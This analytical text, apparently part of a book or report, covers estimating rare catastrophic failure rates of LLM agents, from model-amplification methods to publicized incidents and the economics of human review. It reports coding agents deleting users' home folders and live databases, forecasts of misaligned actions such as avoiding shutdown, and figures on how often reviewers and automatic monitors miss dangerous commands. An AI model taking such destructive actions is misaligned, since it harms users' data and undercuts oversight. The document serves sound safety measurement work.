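Developers often fine-tune a model, meaning that they train it further, to make a particular failure rarer. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the difference between the earlier and later versions to make the failure common again. Before each token, they adjust its probability:

log *p*(altered) = log *p*(earlier) + α × [log *p*(earlier) − log *p*(later)] + a constant

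Setting α = −1 gives the later version, and α = 0 gives the earlier one. Positive values go past the earlier version, in the direction opposite to the fine-tuning.

In one example, a version of Qwen3-8B writes code that compares two secrets. It fails if it uses an ordinary equality test, because the time the test takes can leak information about the secrets. Neither version typically fails in 2,000 attempts, but at α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed.

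Reichherzer and colleagues can estimate the original rate by weighting these failures, as in importance sampling. Their main method instead assumes that each step in α multiplies the failure rate by a constant factor, which they calculate from the token probabilities of the failures. Suppose this factor were 5. The later version is 5.5 steps away, so its failure rate would be 12.1% divided by 5^5.5, or about 1 in 58,000. With a factor of 4, it would be about 1 in 17,000. A modest error in the factor therefore changes the estimate more than threefold.

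They choose α by measuring how far the altered model's answers drift from the earlier version's, which doesn't require grading. For short pieces of code, they needed about 3,600 answers per case and had to grade only 1,024 of them.

They compared 41 estimates of rates as low as a few in 100,000 with direct counts. Extrapolation came within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 cases. On longer code, which can fail in several ways, the two methods sometimes disagreed widely. The table shows four of these cases. Its second column gives the share of directly counted failures whose exact code also appeared among the altered model's failures.

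| Failure rate, direct count | Failures also seen in the altered model | Importance sampling | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8,300 | 0% | 77 times too low | 1.3 times too high |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 11 times too high | 1.2 times too low |
| 1 in 12,500 | 12% | 24 times too low | 8 times too low |
| 1 in 260 | 90% | 1.3 times too high | 5 times too high |

In the first case, importance sampling failed as it had with agent B. Its entire 95% interval was about 50 to 120 times too low. In the second, a single rare failure with a large weight pushed the estimate far too high. Extrapolation avoided the largest errors but was less accurate when the altered model produced nearly all the original failures. A tester can't easily tell which method to trust, because finding out what the altered model missed requires the direct count that these methods are meant to replace.

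Pernice and Aranguri's earlier method, described in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also extrapolates from a less safe variant. It fits a line through several measured failure rates. The 30× reduction was achieved on the model Qwen 3 4B.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation divides a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the chain might have five levels, each reached by a tenth of the samples from the level before. The tester draws samples, scores how close each one is to failure and keeps the closest tenth. The tester then makes small random changes to these to produce a full set of new samples, all at least as close to failure as the cutoff for that tenth. This repeats until failures are common. Multiplying the fractions kept in each round by the fraction of the last set that fails gives an estimate of the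 event's probability.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this method needs about 100,000 samples for an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000, while direct sampling needs 10 million for a 10% error. The difficulty is finding a suitable score. For a bridge, an engineer might use the load on a beam, but a conversation has no obvious measure of how close it is to breaching safety rules.

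Wang and colleagues therefore calculate the score from a model's internal representations. They collect labelled examples of failures and normal cases, then score each new sample by its closeness to the failures. On a standard set of handwritten digits, they estimated how often slight changes to an image make a classifier misread it. Their average error was 400 to 500 times lower than that of traditional subset simulation.

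They also estimated how often users get a language model to break its safety rules, assuming that at least 1 in 1,000 users is trying to. The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. But the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the method's true error could be much larger than 2.6%.

A related approach, splitting, leaves the model unchanged and makes extra copies of samples that seem likely to lead to the rare event. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies it to partly written texts, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* adapts another version of splitting.

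Splitting could work for agents. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs reach a point where the agent is about to clear a folder that contains links to live files. The tester saves the whole environment at that point and continues each run 100 times. If 10 of these 1,000 continuations delete live files, the estimate is 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000. The first 1% is rather uncertain because it is based on only 10 runs. Splitting also helps only if a recognizable point precedes the catastrophe, so it can't help with a sudden error such as a mistyped path.

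### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

The methods so far mostly estimate how often a failure occurs under given conditions. A developer also needs to know how bad the worst case could be across millions of different requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this using extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

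One method starts by estimating each test request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. It then uses only the ten requests with the highest probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability exceeded by one request in *n*. The method assumes that −log *Q*(*n*) falls as a power of *n*, fits this relationship to the ten requests, and extends it to larger values of *n*.

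For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, *Q*(100) is 10⁻⁶ and *Q*(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4, when *n* grew tenfold. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase, it will be about 2.7 for *n* = 10,000 and 1.8 for *n* = 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, although none of the 1,000 test requests produced it more than about once in 10,000 attempts.

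Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast results for up to 90,000, or up to 500,000 for the overall risk. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test requests. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

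| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer overall (from 1,000 test requests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. The extreme-value method is therefore safer, since an underestimate may lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

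Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. In a smaller test with freely written answers, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would elicit the behaviour in more than half of attempts 75% of the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast "misaligned actions", such as avoiding shutdown, but these were answers to multiple-choice questions. A model that chooses the cautious answer on a questionnaire may act differently when it has a shell and a task to finish. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. When no test case had reached a probability of 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast, the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the log-normal method.

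All these forecasts assume that future requests resemble the test requests. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the method normally overestimates risk, but that a rare and dangerous type of request missing from the test can cancel out this safety margin. If one request in 50,000 is of this type, a test of 1,000 will probably include none, in which case its ten riskiest requests will contain no information about the danger.

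Importance sampling could supply the elicitation probabilities that such forecasts need. Angell and colleagues estimated these probabilities for 30% of their reworded requests and accurately predicted the highest risks among the other 70%. But they extrapolated to only about twice as many requests, all reworded from the same originals, while a developer may need to extrapolate to a million times as many.

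### What carries over to agents

Nobody seems to have published a test of these methods on an agent with real tools. The main experiments used short texts, mostly from small models and often with a fixed prompt. An agent's run may contain thousands of tokens, and the run's weight is the product of one ratio for each token the agent writes. If an altered agent makes each token of a catastrophic run 1% less likely than the original does, the weight is about 1.7 after 50 tokens and about 23,000 after 1,000.

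A tester might avoid this by altering the agent only at dangerous steps, such as when it writes a deletion command. All other steps would then have a ratio of 1 and wouldn't affect the weight. This resembles how Angell and colleagues switch back to the original model after a few tokens, but the tester would have to know which steps are dangerous.

The probability of a whole run includes the chance that a server times out or that a user gives a certain reply. If both versions of the agent work in the same environment, these chances are the same in *p* and *g* and cancel out of the ratio *p*/*g*, which makes the randomness of tools and users less of a problem. Angell and colleagues give a formula of this kind for conversations with a simulated user, but they haven't tested it. The altered agent would need a realistic simulation to work in, because nobody should give real tools to an agent designed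 to be destructive.

But altering the agent doesn't make rare events in its surroundings more common. If the agent deletes live files only after a server error that occurs in 1 of 10,000 runs, the tester also has to make that error more common in tests and adjust the estimate to reflect its real frequency. The tester can do this without access to the model by staging a test that always includes the error, but must know how often the error occurs in real use, perhaps from a firm's logs.

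Most firms can't use the methods that alter the model. Steering activations or training a copy requires the model's parameters, and Reichherzer and colleagues' method requires the full token probabilities of two versions of the model. Customers who use a commercial model over the internet usually have neither, so the developer or an auditor with special access would have to produce the estimate.

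Importance sampling still requires a reliable grader, because it estimates how often the grader would flag the original agent's runs, including any false alarms. But reviewing the flagged runs is easier when the test has a few thousand runs instead of millions.

A developer can partly check an estimate by altering the agent in two ways and comparing the results. If one version gives a rate of 1 in 100,000 and the other 1 in 1,000, the higher figure deserves more weight, because large underestimates are more common than large overestimates. Ordinary test runs can also show that an estimate is too low. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more catastrophes in 30,000 ordinary runs would be less than 1 in 250.

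## Inferring rates from publicized incidents

Users of a popular agent can get through more runs in a week than its developer could test in a year, with real files and real permissions. Some of their accidents become public. In principle, anyone can calculate a rate from these reports:

rate = public reports / (runs at risk × chance that an incident becomes public)

Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder in 1 of 50,000 runs. In 5 million runs, it will do so about 100 times. If 4% of these deletions become public, there will be about four reports. An outsider who sees those reports can calculate the failure rate only by knowing both the total number of runs and the share of deletions that become public, and outsiders usually know neither.

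### Runs at risk

The denominator of an incident rate should include only runs in which the agent could have caused the loss. According to the OpenAI statement that Willison quoted, GPT-5.6 Sol's deletions of home folders mostly happened in full-access mode, without the sandbox or auto review. Suppose Codex users complete 100 million runs, 3 million of them without these protections, and lose 30 home folders, all in unprotected runs. The rate for unprotected runs is 1 in 100,000. Dividing by all runs gives about 1 in 3.3 million, which understates the risk of an unprotected run by a factor of about 33.

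The number of users is an even poorer substitute for the number of runs. Zhong and colleagues note that coding agents have reached millions of users, but one user may start one run a month and another fifty a day.

The runs must also come from the same period as the reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the growth in Sol's use "insane" five days after the release, according to The Indian Express (2026). If unprotected runs rose from 100,000 a day in the first week to 500,000 a day for the rest of a 30-day month, the month would contain about 17 times as many runs as the first week. Dividing the first week's reports by the month's runs would then make the rate about 17 times too low.

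### Who reports a loss

An incident becomes public only if the user notices the damage, traces it to the agent and tells somebody who passes it on. Noticing can take months. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database, and the developer learned of it six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

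How much publicity an incident gets depends heavily on how famous the user is. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Matt Shumer's post about Sol got 4.5 million views. Less prominent users may only write on a support forum or issue tracker, so a count of press articles could miss their reports. In the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, users describe losing 700 GB, 370 GB and 240 GB of data. In Codex's public issue tracker, a user called lasertiger reported a loss of more than $10,000 in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*.

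Suppose 1% of users are well known and have a 50% chance of making an accident public, while everyone else has a 0.5% chance. The average chance is then about 1%, and half of all public reports come from the well-known users.

The chance that an incident is reported also changes over time. A new model's first accident is more likely to make the news than its fiftieth. But one report can encourage others. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*, Bruno Lemos at first defended the model and blamed Shumer's settings for the deletion, until Sol deleted Lemos's own database. If publicity raises the chance of reporting from 2% to 20%, the number of reports rises tenfold without any change in the agent.

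Many people who can restore their files from backups in ten minutes probably tell nobody about the deletion, though Joey Kudish, another developer, had backups and still posted about the files that Sol deleted. People without backups have more to complain about but risk ridicule. TechRadar reports that the developer who lost 48,000 files to Claude Code received more than 1,400 responses on Reddit, and that an automatic summary there called the loss "a major skill issue". A commenter on Slashdot pointed out that employees may also have signed confidentiality agreements.

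### Three reports about GPT-5.6 Sol

Shumer, Lemos and Kudish reported deletions within days of Sol's release in July 2026. The Indian Express named all three and cautioned that there was no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault. OpenAI has not published the total number of deletions or the number of runs in which one could have happened, so any calculation of the deletion rate has to rely on assumptions.

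If a million people tried Sol in Codex in those first days, one in ten of them ran it without protections, and each of those people started 10 to 100 runs, then 1 to 10 million runs were at risk. If between 1% and 50% of deletions became public, the three reports represent between 6 and 300 deletions.

| Assumed runs at risk | 1% become public (300 deletions) | 10% become public (30 deletions) | 50% become public (6 deletions) |
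|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 6 in a million |
| 10 million | 3 in 100,000 | 3 in a million | 6 in 10 million |

The highest rate is 500 times the lowest. A firm that starts 10,000 unprotected runs a day should expect three deletions a day at the highest rate, and one every five and a half months at the lowest.

OpenAI described such deletions as extremely rare but gave no number. One Slashdot commenter replied that this could not be true, because most victims would never post about them. Another argued that only unusually careless people could be affected, because otherwise there would be far more reports. The first commenter assumes that victims are unlikely to report a deletion, while the second assumes that they are likely to, and three reports are consistent with either assumption.

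The most useful figure OpenAI could disclose is the total number of deletions, including unreported ones. The rate could then be estimated without the number of reports or the chance that a deletion is reported, which would narrow the range of estimates from 500-fold to tenfold. Disclosing only the number of runs at risk would narrow it to 50-fold.

The table also ignores random variation. Even if outsiders knew the exposure and the probability of reporting exactly, three reports would be compatible with an expected count from about 0.6 to 8.8, a 14-fold range.

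People also tend to calculate a rate only after a cluster of reports attracts attention. Suppose ten equally safe models are each expected to produce one public report in their first week. There is a 57% chance that at least one will produce three or more. An analyst who studied only that model would estimate its rate at three or more times the true value.

The three reports may describe different failures. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, a screenshot from Lemos attributes the clearing of his database to destructive integration tests, which is a different mistake from deleting `$HOME`. Kudish recovered his files. So a rate of home-folder deletions might have to rely on Shumer's report alone, and a rate of permanent losses on two reports at most. None of the three has published a loss in dollars, so it isn't clear how many losses would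 exceed a threshold such as $5,000.

### How incident databases count

A nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs the AI Incident Database. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of 1,400 of its entries, the database has collected public reports since 2020, on the model of aviation and product-safety registries. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm, so an entry isn't proof that the allegation is true.

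Editors group press reports about the same event into one incident. They also treat a later case with the same causes, harms and AI system as a "variant" of the first rather than listing it separately. If a hundred more users had lost their home folders to Sol in the same way, the incident count might not have changed.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles into incidents and hazards. One record, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, covers the whole July cluster. According to its AI-generated summary, the incidents affected users globally, but a few developers' posts don't establish that.

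The number of incidents in July therefore depends on the source.

| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The Indian Express | Developers it names | 3 |
| AI Incident Database | Separate incidents for Shumer and Lemos | 2 |
| AI Incident Database | Press reports attached to these two incidents | 8, possibly with repeats |
| OECD | Incidents | 1 |
| OpenAI, in the statement quoted by Willison | Reports it investigated | "A handful" |

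Duplicate reports are common. *The Agent Incident Registry* began with 602 candidate records from 17 kinds of source and merged 115 of them into others, leaving 487. Merging takes judgment because accounts of the same event can differ. TechRadar's two articles about the 48,000 files give such different explanations that a reader who compared only those might think the articles described two accidents.

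Press attention also affects what a collection contains. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, one security researcher's website is the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted. The registry's searches were in English, so they probably missed events that only non-English media covered.

Some reports blame an agent for a person's mistake. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* compared 253 incident records with the most detailed sources available. It confirmed 168 as written and 76 after corrections, usually to a number, date or model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and the sources contradicted the other two. In one of those two, a headline said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

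An incident caused by a user's mistake doesn't belong in the count of catastrophic actions if the agent didn't issue the destructive command. If a user turns off the sandbox and the agent then issues a destructive command, the incident does count, even though the user arguably made a mistake too. The denominator for the rate of such incidents is the number of runs without a sandbox.

Attributing an incident to a model can also be difficult. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's software had switched from Fable to Opus 4.8 before the agent deleted Sebastien Guillemot's home folder. A user who missed the switch could easily have blamed Fable.

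### Studies that compile incidents

Several recent studies report percentages that look like failure rates but have a different denominator. Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues that users had filed on GitHub about 13 AI coding systems. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 safety failures, including 170 that involved data loss. The failures make up 3.3% of the issues. If users reported the same number of safety failures but half as many other issues, this share would nearly double, even if the agents behaved the same.

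They rated 326 of the 547 failures (60%) as high or critical. These are failures that people thought worth reporting, so the percentage probably overstates how severe a typical failure is. Their top level, for immediate and irreversible harm, includes the $2,400 cloud bill, which would fall below a $5,000 threshold.

*The Agent Incident Registry* found actual harm in 81 of its 336 records of generative AI agents that acted (24%). The others were mostly demonstrations by researchers. The share with actual harm was 8% for agents that needed approval for important actions and 54% for fully autonomous ones. This gap may reflect the mix of records rather than an effect of approval. Vulnerabilities and demonstrations disclosed by researchers, which rarely involve actual victims, made up 23 of the 25 records for approval-gated agents but only 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous ones. The registry's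 compilers state that it has no exposure data and can't support failure rates or rankings of vendors.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* rebuilt 96 reported incidents in isolated environments and ran agents based on five current models in them. The agents repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model. These rates have a proper denominator, the number of runs, but like the results of staged tests, they apply only to runs that contain a known hazard, such as software tests that use a live database. Nobody has measured how often these hazards occur in ordinary use.

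*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly warns that the result of one experiment is not an incident rate for agents in production. In 66.22% of the experiment's 6,560 runs, the agent completed its task but also did something the researchers had defined as unsafe.

The book also cites Tang and colleagues' study of 20,574 real coding sessions. Sessions are a much better denominator than issues or news reports because they include cases where nothing went wrong. A random sample of that size from Sol's unprotected runs would contain about six deletions at the highest rate in the table above and almost certainly none at the lowest. It could therefore rule out the highest rates, but it couldn't distinguish 3 in a million from 6 in 10 million.

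### What incidents can establish

A single well-documented incident proves that a failure can happen. Willison (2025) recorded that in December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac with a command that accidentally included the home folder. Developers of coding agents therefore had reason, seven months before Sol's release, to check the target of every deletion, however rare such errors were.

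Replicating an incident can test whether its reported cause is correct. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* recreated the loss of Replit's live database in a setup where software tests ran on that database. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs. When only the tests' database was changed, to a temporary one, the data survived all 15 runs. This is good evidence that running tests on the live database can cause such a loss, though the researchers could not see Replit's logs.

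Incidents can also reveal missing barriers, such as a sandbox that was off or backups on the same volume as the database. But they can't show how well a barrier works, because its successes seldom make the news. If a sandbox stops 99 of 100 destructive commands, the public may hear only about the one that got through. Even reports of failures often leave out how safeguards performed. For 390 of the 487 records in *The Agent Incident Registry*, the sources contain no information about this.

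Public reports also set a minimum for the number of accidents. If the three reports about Sol are accurate, it made at least three unwanted deletions. If there were at most 10 million runs in which this could have happened, the rate was at least 3 per 10 million runs, and any unreported deletions would make it higher.

### Comparing models

Lemos wrote that no other model had ever deleted his database. This is weak evidence that Sol was more dangerous. If he had completed 1,000 runs with older models that each deleted a database once in 10,000 runs, he would have had a 90% chance of seeing no deletions.

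Two of the users in the OpenAI forum thread lost their files to Codex with GPT-5.4, an earlier model than Sol. Someone who read only the July press reports might wrongly conclude that such deletions began with Sol.

A comparison is easier than an absolute rate if accidents with both models are equally likely to become public. The chance of reporting then cancels out:

rate of A / rate of B = (reports for A / runs at risk for A) / (reports for B / runs at risk for B)

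This is most plausible if the same kind of people use both models in the same tool during the same period. A newly released model attracts more attention than an old one, so comparing each model's first month would be fairer than comparing both in July. The analyst also needs each model's share of the runs at risk, such as 60% for Sol and 40% for the other model, but not the exact number of runs.

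A small number of reports is weak evidence that one model is more dangerous than another, even when both have had equal exposure. Suppose Sol had three reports and another model had none. If the two models were equally dangerous and had equal exposure, all three reports would concern the same model 25% of the time. Meeting the conventional 5% standard would take at least six reports against none. If Sol accounted for 90% of the exposure, all three reports would be about Sol 73% of the time even if it were no more dangerous.

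Turning incidents into tests avoids these problems. A developer can run an old and a new model on the same replicated incidents, with the same hazards and number of attempts. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* puts the cost of testing a new model on its whole collection at $0.54 to $47. The results show which known mistakes the new model still makes, but not mistakes that nobody has reported yet.

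### Aviation and the missing disclosures

Airlines' accident rates are much easier to calculate. In the United States, aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any accident involving death, serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. Airlines also report their flights to the government. The numbers of accidents and flights are therefore both known fairly accurately, and the rate can be calculated without estimating what share of accidents became public.

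Calculating a failure rate requires complete reporting of failures as well as a known number of runs. NASA runs a voluntary system in which pilots and others report safety problems. As *The Agent Incident Registry* notes, NASA warns that these reports can't be used to estimate how often problems occur or whether they are becoming more common. Voluntary reports of agent failures would have the same limitation, even if developers published the number of runs.

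Mandatory reporting can distort comparisons if it applies only to some organizations. The registry's compilers cite this problem in a public database of data breaches, where legal requirements influence which breaches are included. If hospitals had to report destructive actions by agents and shops did not, hospitals' agents would appear more dangerous.

Developers could let others calculate failure rates for agents by publishing the number of runs for each model and permission mode, and the number of destructive actions above a stated threshold of harm. They would also have to say how they searched for these actions and what share of them the search misses. OpenAI evidently can measure use by mode, since Trębacz and colleagues reported that auto review accounted for most of the tokens the company itself used in the Codex desktop app.

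OpenAI has also worked on finding misbehaviour that users don't report. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how reasoning models can detect it from users' replies in conversation. For example, a user who writes "where are my files?" reveals a loss without filing a complaint. This method would miss users who close the session without replying, so the developer would also need to search the agents' commands for deletions of important folders. If some customers' contracts forbid such a search, the developer could publish a rate for the remaining runs.

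Suppose a developer searched 4 million unprotected runs and found 40 unwanted deletions of home folders. If the search caught 80% of deletions staged to test it, the estimated total would be 50, or 1 in 80,000 runs. Allowing for chance, the true rate would probably be between 1 in 112,000 and 1 in 59,000, which is less than a twofold range.

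## Expected loss and the decision to remove human review

A firm that knows both failure rates still has to decide whether a person should check the agent's work. A catastrophic-action rate of 1 in 10,000 may be acceptable if the worst accident costs $500, but not if it costs $200,000. To calculate expected loss, the firm multiplies the probability of each bad outcome by its cost and adds the results.

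### The value of an unsupervised run

Let *B* be the benefit of a completed task, *F* the cost of an ordinary failure, such as the time someone spends noticing it and tidying up, and *L* the loss from a catastrophe. The average value of an unsupervised run is then

value = *sB* − (1 − *s*)*F* − *cL*

A run that completes its task and also destroys something adds *B* and subtracts *L*, so the formula works however often the two kinds of failure occur in the same run.

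Suppose an agent maintains a firm's databases. Each success earns the firm *B* = $50, each ordinary failure costs it *F* = $10, and each catastrophe costs it *L* = $200,000. The agent completes 90% of its tasks and causes a catastrophe in 1 of 10,000 runs. The average run earns $45 from successes, loses $1 to ordinary failures and loses $20 to catastrophes, which leaves $24. Catastrophes are a thousand times rarer than ordinary failures but cost the firm twenty times as much in total.

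One more nine of success turns nine-tenths of the failed runs into successes. Each of these earns *B* and avoids *F*, so the average gain per run is 0.9 × (1 − *s*)(*B* + *F*). One more nine of safety gains 0.9 × *cL* per run, so the nine of success is worth more only if (1 − *s*)(*B* + *F*) exceeds *cL*. Here the two amounts are $6 and $20, so a nine of success adds $5.40 per run and a nine of safety adds $18. Once *c* has fallen to 1 in 100,000, the nine of success is worth more, because a further nine of safety would add only $1.80. If every nine takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy suggested, the developer should add one nine of safety and then work on success.

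*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes a similar formula for a whole deployment, which subtracts the costs of computing, retries, human review and expected failures from the value of correctly completed requests. The paper subtracts costs instead of dividing by them because a ratio favours systems that do very little very cheaply. In its example, each completed request is worth $1. One system costs $0.01 per request and completes 20% of them, while another costs $0.10 per request and completes 90%. The first delivers 20 times its cost and the second only 9 times, but after costs the first earns $0.19 per request and the second $0.80.

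### When review pays for itself

Suppose a person checks each run before its actions take effect, which costs *k* per run and prevents a share *d* of both kinds of loss. Review then saves *d*[(1 − *s*)*F* + *cL*] per run, and the firm can drop it when this amount is below *k*.

If the reviewer costs $8 per run and prevents 90% of losses, review reduces the expected loss in the database example by $18.90 per run, so it is worth keeping. The reduction would still be $18 if the agent never failed a task. If *c* fell to 1 in 100,000, the reduction would be only $2.70, and the firm could drop review even though the agent still failed a tenth of its tasks.

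| Catastrophic-action rate (*c*) | Value of a run without review | Saved by review | Value of a run with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | −$156.00 | $180.90 | $16.90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $24.00 | $18.90 | $34.90 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $42.00 | $2.70 | $36.70 |
| 1 in a million | $43.80 | $1.08 | $36.88 |

Review breaks even when the catastrophe rate per run, *c*, equals (*k*/*d* − (1 − *s*)*F*)/*L*, which is about 1 in 25,000. Showing with 95% confidence that *c* is below this threshold takes about 76,000 runs without a catastrophe, by the rule of three.

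Review also changes which improvement is worth more. When a reviewer prevents 90% of the losses from catastrophes, another nine of success adds $4.59 per run, while another nine of safety adds only $1.80. A firm that intends to keep its reviewers has good reason to prefer an agent that completes more tasks. But another nine of safety would also let the firm drop review, which raises the total value of that improvement to $7.10 per run.

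These figures assume that the reviewer prevents the damage from a failed task but doesn't complete it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who redoes the task after detecting an error. If the reviewer could do this at no extra cost, review would save $23.40 per run at a *c* of 1 in 10,000 and $7.20 at 1 in 100,000. The break-even rate would fall to about 1 in 69,000.

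### How much a reviewer catches

A reviewer who prevents 90% of losses may be unusually good. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people who checked a computer-operating agent's work by reading the usual long list of its steps missed small errors with large effects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and need to supervise the agent while it works.

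In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. With *d* that low, review would save $2.86 per run in the database example but cost $8. Review is worth paying for only if it prevents at least 38% of losses. If it prevents less, the agent is still no safer to run unsupervised. Each unreviewed run loses $20 to catastrophes on average, so the firm needs a better check or a safer agent.

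The share of errors a reviewer catches also depends on their effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes skimming as rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. It cites research in which people examined an AI's output more carefully when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. Someone who reviews 20 runs a day would encounter a catastrophe that occurs in 1 of 10,000 runs about once in 500 working days, and may have stopped looking for it by then.

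Reviewers also block some successful runs. If they block a share *f* of these and nobody reverses the decision, review costs *k* + *fsB* instead of *k*. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested a model that checks whether a customer-service agent has finished its task. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) but also 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). If the database reviewer blocked 17% of successful runs, review would cost $15.65 instead of $8, and the firm could drop review at a *c* of about 1 in 12,000.

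Zhang and colleagues also compared the value of this check with that of giving the agent a prewritten plan for each task. They assumed several values for a success and two for the loss from accepting a wrong result. The table shows the average value per run on retail tasks that change something, such as refunds and cancellations.

| Loss from accepting a wrong result | Value of a plan | Value of a final check |
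|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1.97 | $1.53 |
| $200 | $35.13 | $97.31 |

The check becomes a better choice than the plan at a loss somewhere between $3.40 and $5.20. The lower figure includes a difference in success rates that the check can't have caused, because the check runs after the agent has finished. It can stop a shop from relying on a wrong result, but it runs too late to prevent the agent from issuing a refund, so its *d* for irreversible actions is zero.

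An automatic reviewer that checks commands before they run can lower *c* directly. Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of the dangerous actions in Anthropic's sample of real cases. If a similar reviewer did equally well on the database agent, *c* would fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 59,000, and human review would cost more than it saved. If it missed 81%, as auto mode did in Ji and colleagues' test with ambiguous requests, *c* would fall only to about 1 in 12,000. A person who caught 90% of the remaining catastrophes would still be worth $8 per run. But Anthropic's testers refused only 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode had missed, so a second human check might catch far less than 90%.

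### When the success rate decides

For other agents, ordinary failures have a higher expected cost than catastrophes. Suppose an agent writes financial analyses in a sandbox, using copies of the firm's data. A faulty analysis costs $100 to find and repair. The worst accident costs $500 and happens in 1 of 10,000 runs, so *cL* is only $0.05.

If everything else is as in the database example, review saves about $9.05 per run, slightly more than its cost of $8. It would still save $9 if the agent never caused a catastrophe. But if the success rate rose from 90% to 99%, review would save only 95 cents, and the firm could drop it. Review saves more than it costs only when the success rate is below about 91.2%.

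This firm also needs far fewer test runs to find out whether it can drop review. If the agent's true success rate is 95%, about 300 runs will usually be enough to show that it exceeds 91.2%, while the database firm needs 76,000 clean runs.

The larger of (1 − *s*)*F* and *cL* determines whether the success rate or the catastrophic-action rate matters more for review. These are $1 and $20 for the database agent, and $10 and $0.05 for the analyst. The analyst's sandbox accounts for much of the difference because it limits *L*. A firm that can't show its agent is safe enough may therefore be able to limit the possible damage instead.

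### Uncertainty about the catastrophic-action rate

A firm rarely knows *c* exactly. Its expected loss depends on the probability-weighted average of the possible values, which can be far from the most likely value. Suppose the database firm thinks there is a 90% chance that *c* is 1 in a million and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The average is slightly above 1 in 10,000, and more than 99% of it comes from the less likely value.

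Review therefore saves about $19.06 per run on average. The firm should keep review, even though there is a 90% chance that the firm is paying $8 to save $1.08. It can drop review only once the chance of the higher rate is below about 3.8%.

Clean runs can provide this assurance quickly. An agent with a *c* of 1 in 1,000 has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a catastrophe, so slightly more than 1,000 clean runs would lower the firm's probability for that rate from 10% to 3.8%. So few runs are enough because the firm considered only two possible rates. If *c* might also be 1 in 10,000, which is still too high to drop review, 1,000 clean runs would provide almost no evidence against that rate.

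The rule of three is stricter than an expected-loss calculation requires, because it gives an upper bound instead of an average. If a firm initially considers every value of *c* from zero to one equally likely, its average estimate after *n* clean runs is 1/(*n* + 2). The firm would need about 25,000 clean runs to drop review, a third of the number the rule of three requires.

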